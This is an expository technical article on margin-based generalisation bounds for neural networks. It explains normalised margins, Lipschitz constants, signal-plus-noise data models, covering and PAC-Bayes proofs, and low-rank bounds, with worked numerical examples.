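# Margin-based generalisation bounds for neural networks, and why their tail-probability form can be tight for signal-plus-noise data

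## Margins, weight norms and signal-plus-noise data

A margin-based generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how often a classifier errs on new data, given how confidently it classifies and how large its weights are. Statisticians worked out such bounds in the 1990s for support vector machines, boosting and small neural networks. Interest revived after experiments published in 2017 showed that standard deep networks can fit training images with random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) pointed out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that if a network can produce every possible labelling of its training set, counting labellings cannot distinguish it from the collection of all functions. Margins offer a finer measure, because two networks that fit their training data perfectly can still differ in how large their weights must be to reach a given confidence.

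Margin bounds for neural networks take two main forms. The classical form holds for any data distribution and shrinks in proportion to one over the margin. The tail-probability form assumes that each input consists of a fixed signal plus random noise, and it shrinks much faster, like exp(−margin²). The two forms also define the margin differently.

### Errors and margins

A classifier receives an input x, a list of d numbers, and must predict a label y that is either +1 or −1. A neural network f turns x into a real number, and the sign of that number is the prediction. The test error is the probability that the prediction is wrong on a new example from the same source as the training data. The training error is the fraction of the n training examples that the network predicts incorrectly, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors.

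Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, distinguish bounds on the gap between training and test error from bounds on the test error. Adding the training error to a gap bound always gives an error bound, but an error bound may not yield a gap bound. When the training error is zero, the two are the same. Theorists call a bound of 1 or more vacuous, because no error can exceed 1. With two equally common classes, a bound of 0.6 is hardly more useful, since random guessing achieves 0.5.

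For a network with output f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y·f(x). It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, and its size measures confidence. An output of 2.3 gives a margin of 2.3 if the label is +1 and −2.3 if the label is −1. With more than two classes, the network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is then the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If the scores are 1.2, 0.4 and 3.0 and the third class is correct, the margin is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. The training margin, γ, is usually the smallest margin over the training set.

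### Dividing by the size of the weights

Raw margins are meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Consider a two-layer network f(x) = Σ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x), where the function max(0, z), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling every weight doubles both the ReLU outputs and the aⱼ that multiply them, so the network's output becomes four times as large. In a five-layer network it would become 32 times as large. Every margin grows by the same factor, but the predictions and the test error don't change. If a bound depended on the raw margin alone, scaling up the weights would push it towards zero.

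Raw margins can also be a poor guide to generalisation in real networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins of the two networks had similar distributions, although the second network had learned nothing that would help it classify new images. Dividing the margins by a measure of weight size made the random-label task look clearly harder.

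Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A network with weights θ is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by cᵏ. ReLU networks qualify if they have no bias terms (constants added inside each neuron), and k is then the number of layers. The normalised margin is

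γ / ‖θ‖ᵏ,

where ‖θ‖ is the root of the summed squares of all the weights. Rescaling the network changes the top and the bottom by the same factor, so the ratio stays put. Lyu and Li also give a version that divides by the product of the layers' norms. It has an advantage: doubling one layer and halving the next leaves both the function and the product unchanged, whereas ‖θ‖ generally moves.

Either of two matrix norms can be used for this. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector, meaning the largest value of ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For example, the identity matrix in 10,000 dimensions has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 100. Bartlett and colleagues normalise by the product of the spectral norms, times a correction factor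 that adds up contributions from the layers.

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, both norms equal the ordinary length of w, and the normalised margin of a correctly classified point is its distance from the boundary between the two predictions. With w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), labelled +1, the margin is 7 and the length of w is 5, so x lies 7/5 = 1.4 from the boundary.

### The Lipschitz constant

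Something similar holds for networks, with the Lipschitz constant in place of the length of w. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. Suppose x has margin q > 0. The output is zero at any point x′ on the decision boundary, so it changes by q between x and x′, and x′ must be at least q/L away from x. A disturbance shorter than q/L therefore cannot flip the prediction.

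The product of the spectral norms gives an upper limit on L. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out the ingredients. A matrix W sends the difference x − x′ to W(x − x′), whose length is at most ‖W‖·‖x − x′‖. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. And when one function follows another, their constants multiply at worst: the first stretches a difference by at most its own constant, and the second stretches what comes out by at most its own. Working through the layers of a ReLU network gives

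L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖Wₖ‖.

The inequality is often loose. For example, the one-dimensional network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so L is 1. Each of its two layers has weights 1 and −1, with spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) explains that the product equals L only if each activation layer maps the output direction that one matrix amplifies most onto the input direction that the next matrix amplifies most. In an idealised case, with one dominant direction per layer and no relation between successive directions, each activation layer multiplies the overestimate by about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the product overestimates L by a factor of roughly 100.

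Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP) even for two-layer networks, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that even approximating L within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. The product therefore remains in wide use. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular choice for large networks, but warns that it can be far too conservative because the only property of ReLU it uses is its Lipschitz constant of 1. Replacing L with the product in an error bound keeps the bound valid but makes it weaker.

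### Inputs made of signal and noise

The tail-probability bound needs a model of the data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, use a simple one to build intuition. Toss a fair coin to choose the correct label y = ±1. Then set

x = yμ + ξ,

where μ is a fixed signal vector and ξ is noise, with d independent, normally distributed coordinates of mean zero and standard deviation σ (Frei and colleagues take σ = 1). Finally, flip the recorded label with probability η, the label-noise rate. The noise ξ blurs the inputs, while η corrupts the answers. No classifier, however good, can have a test error below η when the test labels carry the same flips.

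Let d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 3. A typical noise vector has length about 100, so it is much longer than the signal. But the noise spreads over all 10,000 directions, and its standard deviation along μ is only 1. With no label flips, a classifier that knew μ and predicted the sign of μ·x would err only when a standard normal variable fell below −3, which happens about 0.13% of the time. Learning is harder because the algorithm has to find μ.

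Assumptions about signal-plus-noise data vary between papers. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, allow any independent sub-Gaussian noise coordinates, meaning coordinates whose tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's. Their model covers the case where only a few of the d coordinates carry signal, and it lets an adversary choose which labels to corrupt, up to a fixed budget. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, also require the noise to be strongly log-concave, which guarantees that Lipschitz functions of the noise stay close to their averages. Gaussian noise satisfies this condition.

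Both papers assume many more dimensions than examples, with d at least of order n² log n. Independent noise vectors then have squared lengths near σ²d but inner products of order only σ²√d, so the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. A classifier can therefore use the noise in each example to fit its label, even a wrong one. This is called benign overfitting when the test error still stays close to the best possible.

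The XOR variant of this model shows what a nonlinear network adds, because a linear classifier works well on the original model but not on the variant. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the variant with two orthogonal signal vectors of equal length, μ₁ and μ₂. Inputs with correct label +1 are centred at μ₁ or −μ₁, with equal chance, and inputs with correct label −1 are centred at μ₂ or −μ₂. Gaussian noise and label flips enter as before. Each class has the same distribution when every input x is replaced by −x, so for any w, w·x is positive for half of each class, and every linear classifier has an error of one half on the correct labels. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) shows that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent reach an error close to the label-noise rate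 on data of this kind. Four neurons are enough in principle, because |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x| is a sum of four ReLU terms that is large and positive near ±μ₁ and large and negative near ±μ₂.

### Why training favours large margins

Margin bounds matter more because the usual training procedure tends to produce large margins, even though its objective does not explicitly maximise them. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in steps to reduce a loss, here the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−margin)) averaged over the training set. For a linear model on linearly separable data, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weight vector w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This happens because, as w grows, the exponential tail of the loss leaves only the examples with the smallest margins noticeably affecting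 the gradient. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks slowly, like 1/log t after t steps for almost all data sets, while the loss shrinks like 1/t, so the margin can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero.

Lyu and Li prove that, for homogeneous networks, training drives the weights in the limit towards stationary points of the margin problem, which is to minimise ‖θ‖² subject to every training margin being at least 1. This happens because a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the training loss is small enough. A stationary point satisfies the problem's first-order optimality conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These conditions guarantee the maximum margin for linear models but not for deep networks, where a stationary point may have a smaller margin.

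Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, show that the global minimum of the logistic loss plus a vanishingly small weight penalty attains the largest normalised margin, though an algorithm still has to find that minimum. Other optimisers are biased towards other margins, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two of them, again through KKT conditions, with the margin defined relative to a general norm.

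### The two bounds

Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for the chance of an unlucky training set, the classical margin bound reads

test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + C·L·B/(γ√n),

where C is a constant, B is the typical length of an input and L stands for the product of the spectral norms. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues has this shape, with their correction factor multiplying L. Wei and colleagues give a version that normalises by the Frobenius norm.

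The tail-probability bound reads

test error ≤ η + exp(−c·m²), with m = (expected margin)/(L·σ).

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the dimension, and for Gaussian noise it can be 1/2. Chatterji and Long prove the linear case, in which the expected margin is μ·w and L is the length of w. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei and colleagues prove a version for two-layer networks, with ‖W‖_F of the first layer as L and a factor of 2 before the exponential.

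The classical bound uses the training margin, which can be computed from the network and its training examples with their recorded labels, including any wrong ones. The tail-probability bound uses the expected margin, which is the average margin for each class on fresh, correctly labelled examples and cannot be computed directly from the training set. Under label noise, a network may fit flipped labels with a tiny training margin while its expected margin stays large.

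In the earlier example, let d = 10,000, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 3 and η = 0, and take the linear classifier with unit weight vector along μ, so that L = 1 and the expected margin is 3. The tail-probability bound is exp(−4.5), about 1.1%, and the true error is 0.13%. In the classical bound, B is about 100, so with γ = 1 and C = 1 the second term is 100/√n. At n = 10,000 this term equals 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a million examples, and about 2.3% of them will have margins below 1 and add to the first term. The number of examples does not appear in the tail-probability bound and affects it only through training, which determines the expected margin.

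## Margin bounds that hold for any data distribution

The classical bound assumes only that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that no input has norm greater than some number B. The proof for a linear classifier takes about a page, and the proofs for neural networks follow the same outline but replace the steps that depend on linearity.

### The linear case

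Let f(x) = w·x, where w has length at most R. Errors are awkward to work with directly because a tiny change in w can flip a prediction, so we use the ramp loss, which changes continuously with w. For an example with margin q = y·f(x), the ramp loss is 1 when q ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 as q rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. With γ = 2, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.75. Every error has a loss of 1, so the average ramp loss on fresh data is at least the test error. The loss is never more than 1 and is 0 for margins above γ, so the average on the training set is at most the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ. We still need to show that the average loss on fresh data cannot be much larger than the average on the training set.

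If w were fixed before the data were drawn, then by Hoeffding's inequality the gap between the two averages would exceed √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. But the learner picks w after seeing the data, and may pick one that does well on them only by chance. The proof therefore has to bound G, the largest gap over all w of length at most R, which is called a uniform convergence bound. Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a concentration result for quantities that no single example can change much, G is then below its mean plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

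The mean of G yields to a trick called symmetrisation. Imagine a second, "ghost" sample of n examples from the same source. Its average ramp loss equals the true average in expectation, so the mean of G is at most the mean of the largest difference between the averages on the two samples. The i-th example and its ghost have the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average, and a swap multiplies the i-th difference by −1. We can therefore multiply every difference by a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Separating the two samples again leaves twice the Rademacher complexity, which for a class F of functions is

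Rad(F) = the average, over random signs, of the largest value of (1/n)·Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ) among f in F.

It measures how well the class can match coin flips on the given inputs. A class with one function has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the training inputs has complexity 1, and the bound is then useless. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the complexity averaged over training sets with the complexity on the actual training set, and the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most R satisfies

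test error ≤ (average ramp loss on the training set) + 2·Rad(ramp losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The margin enters through the slope of the ramp, which is 1/γ. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, passing a class of functions through a map of slope at most 1/γ multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. The proof replaces the ramp loss one example at a time. Fixing every sign except the first and averaging over that one leaves half the maximum, over pairs w and w′, of a sum in which the first example contributes the difference between its ramp loss under w and under w′. That difference is at most 1/γ times the difference between the two margins, so the margin divided by γ can replace the ramp loss. Repeating this for all n examples removes the ramp. The labels then drop out because εᵢyᵢ is also a random sign.

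Only the complexity of the linear functions is left. Among vectors w of length at most R, the one that maximises w·v points along v, so the complexity is R/n times the average length of Σ εᵢxᵢ. This sum is a random walk. In its average squared length the cross terms cancel, leaving Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nB². So the complexity is at most RB/√n, and

test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + 2RB/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

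The input dimension d no longer appears in the bound, because a random walk of n steps of length B ends about B√n from its start in any number of dimensions. The constant C from the classical bound is 2 here, so the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions needs four million examples instead of one million to bring the middle term down to 0.1. The last term then adds only 0.0024 at δ = 1%.

We fixed γ in advance in the proof, but we'd like to choose it after looking at the training margins. To allow this, we prove the bound for every value on the grid RB, RB/2, RB/4 and so on, giving the j-th value (counting from 0) a failure probability of δ/((j+1)(j+2)). These probabilities add up to δ. For any γ up to RB, some grid value lies between γ/2 and γ, and using it at most doubles the middle term. The last term grows only slightly. With RB/γ = 100, for example, the grid value is the one with j =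 7, and ln(2/δ) grows by ln 72, or about 4.3. The norm of w doesn't need a grid, because rescaling w to length 1 rescales its margins by the same factor.

### Covering a network layer by layer

For a network, no simple formula gives the function that best matches the coin flips, so Bartlett and colleagues use a covering argument instead. A cover of a set at scale ε is a finite list of its members such that every member lies within ε of one on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Here, each member of the set is the table of outputs that a network with given norms produces on the n training inputs, and the distance between two tables is the Frobenius norm of their difference.

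The argument starts with one layer. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let A be any matrix with D rows and m columns whose column lengths sum to at most a. Then XA is a weighted sum of matrices that each have one column of X, scaled to length 1 and given a plus or minus sign, in one column and zeros elsewhere. There are 2Dm such matrices, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weights sum to at most a·‖X‖_F.

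Maurey's sparsification lemma now limits how many blocks a good approximation needs. Draw N blocks at random, each with probability proportional to its weight, and average them with the right scaling. The average has the correct mean, and its expected squared distance from XA is at most (a‖X‖_F)²/N. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so N = (a‖X‖_F/ε)² blocks, rounded up, suffice for accuracy ε. There are at most (2Dm)ᴺ ways to choose them, which gives

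ln(covering number) ≤ (a‖X‖_F/ε)²·ln(2Dm), up to the rounding.

The size of the matrix enters the bound only through a logarithm. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, if ε is a tenth of a‖X‖_F, then 100 blocks are enough and the logarithm of the covering number is at most about 1,450. By comparison, the logarithm of the number of points in a grid with only two values for each of the million weights is about 693,000.

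The next step joins the layers. Suppose we have approximated the outputs of one ReLU layer, for all training inputs at once, with error e. The next weight matrix Wᵢ multiplies this error by at most its spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖, and covering Wᵢ adds a new error εᵢ. An error made at layer i therefore grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of all later layers before it reaches the output. The data arriving at layer i have grown by at most the product of the spectral norms of all earlier layers. Together, these two bounds bring the full product of spectral norms into the covering number.

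The total error can be divided among the layers in any proportions. If layer i gets a share αᵢ, with the shares adding to 1, the logarithm of the covering number contains the sum of cᵢ²/αᵢ², where cᵢ is the ratio of layer i's column-length norm (for the transposed matrix) to its spectral norm. Shares proportional to cᵢ^(2/3) minimise this sum, which then equals (Σ cᵢ^(2/3))³. This minimisation produces the exponents in the final theorem.

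Dudley's entropy integral bounds Rademacher complexity using covering numbers. A single cover would give a rate of only about n^(−1/4), because making the cover finer reduces the approximation error but increases the number of functions in it. Dudley's method approximates each function through a sequence of covers, halving the scale ε at each step, and adds up the complexity of the small corrections between successive covers. Here the logarithm of the covering number grows like 1/ε², so its square root grows as fast as the corrections shrink. Every scale therefore contributes about the same amount, and because there are about ln n scales, the total is of order ln(n)/√n. A final union bound over grids of margins and norms, as in the linear case, removes the need to fix either in advance.

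### The spectral complexity

Write ‖W‖_row for the sum of the lengths of the rows of W, each row holding the incoming weights of one neuron. For a network with k weight matrices, Bartlett and colleagues define the spectral complexity as

S = ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖Wₖ‖ × ( Σ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖_row / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where the Mᵢ are reference matrices fixed before training. Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every margin γ > 0 and every choice of weights satisfy

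test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + C·‖X‖_F·S·ln(h)·ln(n)/(γn) + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n),

apart from some further logarithmic terms. Here h is the largest dimension of any layer, the input included. When all inputs have length B, ‖X‖_F is B√n, and the middle term takes the familiar form B·S/(γ√n).

The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If an activation function has a Lipschitz constant above 1, that constant also multiplies the product. The sum in the second factor reflects how rich a set of functions the weight matrices allow. With Mᵢ = 0, each ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 when only one neuron in the layer has incoming weights. For the identity matrix of size h, the ratio is h. If all k layers have the same ratio c, the second factor is k^(3/2)·c, so it grows with depth even when c = 1.

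The theorem measures the weights from reference matrices, which can be set to a sensible starting point. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. The bound then stays small if training moves the network only a little from copying its input. For AlexNet, they use zero matrices.

The number of classes does not appear explicitly in the theorem because the margin can change by at most twice the change in the vector of scores, however many scores there are. Earlier proofs handled each score separately, which introduced a factor that grew with the number of classes. Covering with the Frobenius norm instead of ‖W‖_row would introduce an extra factor of the dimension, even when X is the identity matrix.

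The constant is large, at 72 before the union over grids and 144 afterwards. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and h = 3,072, the product of the constant and the two logarithms alone is about 60 after dividing by √n, so the theorem is better suited to comparing networks than to certifying an error rate.

### The Frobenius-norm version

Another approach keeps the Rademacher complexity but removes the layers one at a time, a method called peeling. Removing the last layer multiplies the bound by that layer's Frobenius norm, and removing the ReLU beneath it multiplies the bound by 2, so removing k layers introduces a factor of about 2ᵏ. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out that this exponential factor comes from the method of proof. Their example is a chain of ReLU layers in which every layer after the first is a single positive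 number. The chain computes the same functions as one neuron regardless of its length, so its complexity cannot depend on its depth.

Their remedy is to peel inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of a quantity Z by (1/λ)·ln(average of exp(λZ)). Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm, so k layers contribute k·ln 2 instead of 2ᵏ. Under a limit on the Frobenius norm, the matrix that maximises the exponential puts all its weight into a single row, so the problem reduces to one neuron. That neuron's sum can be positive or negative, and covering both cases introduces the factor of 2.

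After all the layers have gone, what remains is the random walk from the linear case, multiplied by P, the product of the Frobenius norms. Its fluctuations have sub-Gaussian tails, so they add at most λP²nB²/2. The total is

(k·ln 2)/λ + λP²nB²/2 + PB√n,

and the best λ balances the first two terms. Dividing by n gives

Rad ≤ P·B·(√(2k·ln 2) + 1)/√n.

For five layers the depth factor is 3.6 where the older method had 32. For fifty layers it is 9.3, against about 10¹⁵.

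Golowich and colleagues can remove even the factor √k, but the bound then shrinks more slowly with n, like n^(−1/4). If the product of the Frobenius norms is modest and the product of the spectral norms is not too small, then at least one layer must be close to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 layer passes on a single number, so the network behaves like a shallow network followed by a function of one variable, and the later layers add very little complexity. The resulting bound depends on depth and width only through the norms. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence can still be large. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, then P = 2ᵏ, and the bound again grows exponentially with depth. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the result using limits on both the Frobenius and the spectral norm of each layer.

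Wei and colleagues combine the result of Golowich and colleagues with their own theorem on weakly regularised training. Let γ* be the largest normalised margin, γ/‖θ‖ᵏ, that the architecture can reach on the training set. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means limits P to (‖θ‖²/k)^(k/2), and for the global minimum of the loss with a vanishing weight penalty the main term of the bound becomes

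B/(γ*·k^((k−1)/2)·√n), up to a constant.

Greater depth may not tighten the bound, because γ* tends to fall as the power of k in the denominator grows. A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting the extra weights to zero, so γ* never decreases with width and the bound never gets looser.

Wei and colleagues consider a variant of the XOR data in which the first two coordinates are (±1, 0) for label +1 and (0, ±1) for label −1, and every other coordinate is an independent random ±1. The four-neuron network |x₁| − |x₂| has eight weights of size 1 and a margin of 1 on every example, so ‖θ‖² is 8 and γ* is at least 1/8. Since the inputs have length √(d−1), the main term is of order √(d/n). The bound can therefore be informative with a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even though all but two coordinates are noise. For two-layer networks of infinite width, Wei and colleagues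 also prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps.

### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound without covering numbers. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to randomised classifiers. We fix a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and may choose any distribution Q after training. The average error of a network drawn from Q then exceeds its average training error by at most √(KL(Q‖P)/n), up to constants and logarithms, where the KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P.

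We want a guarantee for one trained network, though, and the margin provides it. Let Q be the trained weights plus random noise. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every allowed input. The gap between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. Wherever the trained network errs, the noisy network has a margin below γ/2, and a training example on which the noisy network's margin is below γ/2 had a margin below γ to begin with. Discarding the noise values that move the scores too far costs little, since they make up at most half of the distribution. The result is

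test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

Neyshabur and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every weight in θ, and use a Gaussian prior with the same τ centred at zero. The KL divergence between the distribution of noisy weights and the prior is ‖θ‖²/(2τ²). This shrinks as τ grows, so we want the largest τ that still keeps the change in the network's output small relative to the margin. A network that tolerates more noise needs less precise weights, so there are fewer distinguishable networks to choose among.

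Finding this τ takes two estimates. One concerns the network. If noise Uᵢ in layer i has spectral norm at most ‖Wᵢ‖/k, then the output changes by at most

e·B·‖W₁‖·…·‖Wₖ‖·Σ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most ‖Wᵢ‖(1 + 1/k) and adds the effect of its own noise. Over k layers, the (1 + 1/k) factors multiply to (1 + 1/k)ᵏ, which never exceeds e.

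The other estimate bounds the spectral norms of the noise matrices. A matrix with h² independent Gaussian entries has a Frobenius norm of about τh, but its spectral norm is much smaller because the random entries don't combine to stretch any one direction. A concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least one half, all k noise matrices have spectral norms of at most τ√(2h·ln(4kh)). For h = 1,000 and k = 5, this is 141τ, compared with a Frobenius norm of about 1,000τ.

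Setting the resulting change in output equal to γ/4 determines τ. Up to constants and after balancing the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm (which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged), τ is γ divided by k·B·√(h·ln(4kh)) and by the product of k − 1 of the spectral norms. Putting this into ‖θ‖²/(2τ²) gives a second term of order

(B/γ)·‖W₁‖·…·‖Wₖ‖·√( k²·h·ln(kh)·Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖² / n ).

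Because τ depends on the trained weights and a prior cannot, Neyshabur and colleagues repeat the argument for a grid of possible spectral norms, just as the linear proof used a grid of margins.

This proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights only for the analysis, and we choose its size τ. The inputs can have any distribution, provided their length is at most B. In signal-plus-noise data, the noise ξ is in the inputs, and its scale σ is set by the data. The tail-probability bound also uses the concentration of Gaussian noise, but applies it to the noise in a fresh input.

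Apart from logarithms, the covering bound is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, since ‖W‖_row is at most √h·‖W‖_F. The two agree when all neurons in each layer have incoming weight vectors of the same length. However, the PAC-Bayes proof is shorter and easier to modify.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their bound with one based on counting parameters, which has an error term of order √(k²h²/n). In the most favourable case, where B times the product of spectral norms is comparable to γ, their bound is smaller only if ‖Wᵢ‖_F is well below √(h/k)·‖Wᵢ‖. The ratio of the two norms is at most √h, which it reaches when all singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) are equal. With h = 1,000 and k = 5, the ratio must be well below 14, and its maximum is about 32. A matrix of random weights doesn't meet this condition, so the norm-based bound can be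 smaller only if training has left some structure in the weights.

### Low-rank weights

One such structure is low rank, meaning that most singular values are zero or nearly so. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives a bound that uses this structure. The bound is motivated by networks without activation functions, whose layers multiply to a single matrix A. If A is written as a product of k matrices, the smallest possible sum of their squared Frobenius norms is k·Σ sⱼ^(2/k), where the sⱼ are the singular values of A. As k grows, all non-zero singular values count almost equally, so a penalty on the squared weights acts increasingly like a penalty on rank. Related work finds a similar tendency in networks with activation functions.

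The soft rank of a weight matrix W with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … is Σ (sⱼ/s₁)ᵖ, where p lies between 0 and 2. At p = 0 it is the ordinary rank, and at p = 2 it is ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖². A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.01 has rank 1,000, but its soft rank is about 11 at p = 1 and 1.1 at p = 2.

In the bound of Ledent and colleagues, each layer contributes, up to logarithms and powers of the depth,

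(B·‖W₁‖·…·‖Wₖ‖/γ)^(2p/(p+2)) · (soft rank)^(2/(p+2)) · h^(1 + p/(p+2))

to a sum that is then divided by n, and the bound on the gap is the square root of the result. The proof splits each weight matrix in two. Singular values above a threshold form a matrix of low rank, which has few free parameters, so the cover just needs a grid over them. The rest form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, to which a norm-based covering bound applies. Choosing the threshold to balance the two parts produces the exponents. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training.

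At p = 0 the factor containing the margin disappears, and the bound becomes a parameter count in which a layer of width h and rank r has about hr parameters instead of h². As p increases, the norms and the margin matter more, but even at p = 2 the bound grows only like γ^(−1/2), while the other bounds grow like 1/γ. The drawback is that it still depends explicitly on the width. Ledent and colleagues also give a version that replaces the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms with the sizes of the activations on the training data, which are usually much smaller.

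The table compares the bounds for an idealised network with k = 5 layers of width h = 1,000. Each weight matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, and all neurons in a layer have incoming weight vectors of equal length. The entries are the factors that multiply 1/√n, without constants and logarithms, when B/γ = 1, which is about as favourable as the margin can be in this network.

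| Bound | Factor | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering (Bartlett and colleagues) and PAC-Bayes (Neyshabur and colleagues) | (B/γ)·k^(3/2)·√(hr) | 500 | 1,118 | 3,536 |
| Frobenius norms (Golowich and colleagues) | (B/γ)·√k·r^(k/2) | 13 | 707 | 224,000 |
| Low rank, p = 0 (Ledent and colleagues) | k·√(hr) | 224 | 500 | 1,581 |
| Parameter count | k·h | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

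Squaring a factor gives roughly the number of examples at which the bound stops being vacuous. The Frobenius bound is by far the best at rank 2 and by far the worst at rank 100, because it multiplies the layers' ranks while the others add them. The low-rank bound is less sensitive to rank, and its advantage grows with B/γ because its factor at p = 0 does not contain B/γ.

### Normalisation layers and shaped noise

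Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the signals inside the network to a standard mean and variance. A layer that divides its signals by a standard deviation above 1 shrinks differences between inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is below 1. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) shows that the upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant becomes the product of the spectral norms times the product of the normalisation layers' constants. In a ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 20 batch-normalisation layers, Than measured the second product at about 10⁻²⁵. Than also proves that, without normalisation, the product of spectral norms is the best possible limit in general, because some networks with the given spectral norms attain it.

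The argument is more convincing for batch normalisation than for layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation divides each signal by a fixed number, which shrinks all differences by a known factor. Layer normalisation computes the standard deviation afresh from each input. Than's guarantee for layer normalisation uses the smallest possible standard deviation, which is close to zero because an input's signals can all be equal. The limit stays finite only because a small constant is added for numerical safety. To benefit from layer normalisation, a bound has to depend on the inputs that actually occur. Than's generalisation bound therefore uses local Lipschitz constants, which describe the network's sensitivity in each region of inputs separately.

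The PAC-Bayes proof has a similar weakness, in that it adds equal noise to every weight although a network may be far more sensitive to some weights than to others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise have any covariance. They introduce a sensitivity matrix A such that noise u in the weights changes no score by more than ‖Au‖, and then choose the covariance that makes (an upper limit on) the KL divergence smallest. The solution, relative to the prior variance, is the inverse of

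I + (16κ‖θ‖²/γ²)·AᵀA, with κ ≈ 4.05.

It gives little noise to directions in which the output is sensitive and nearly the full prior variance to the others.

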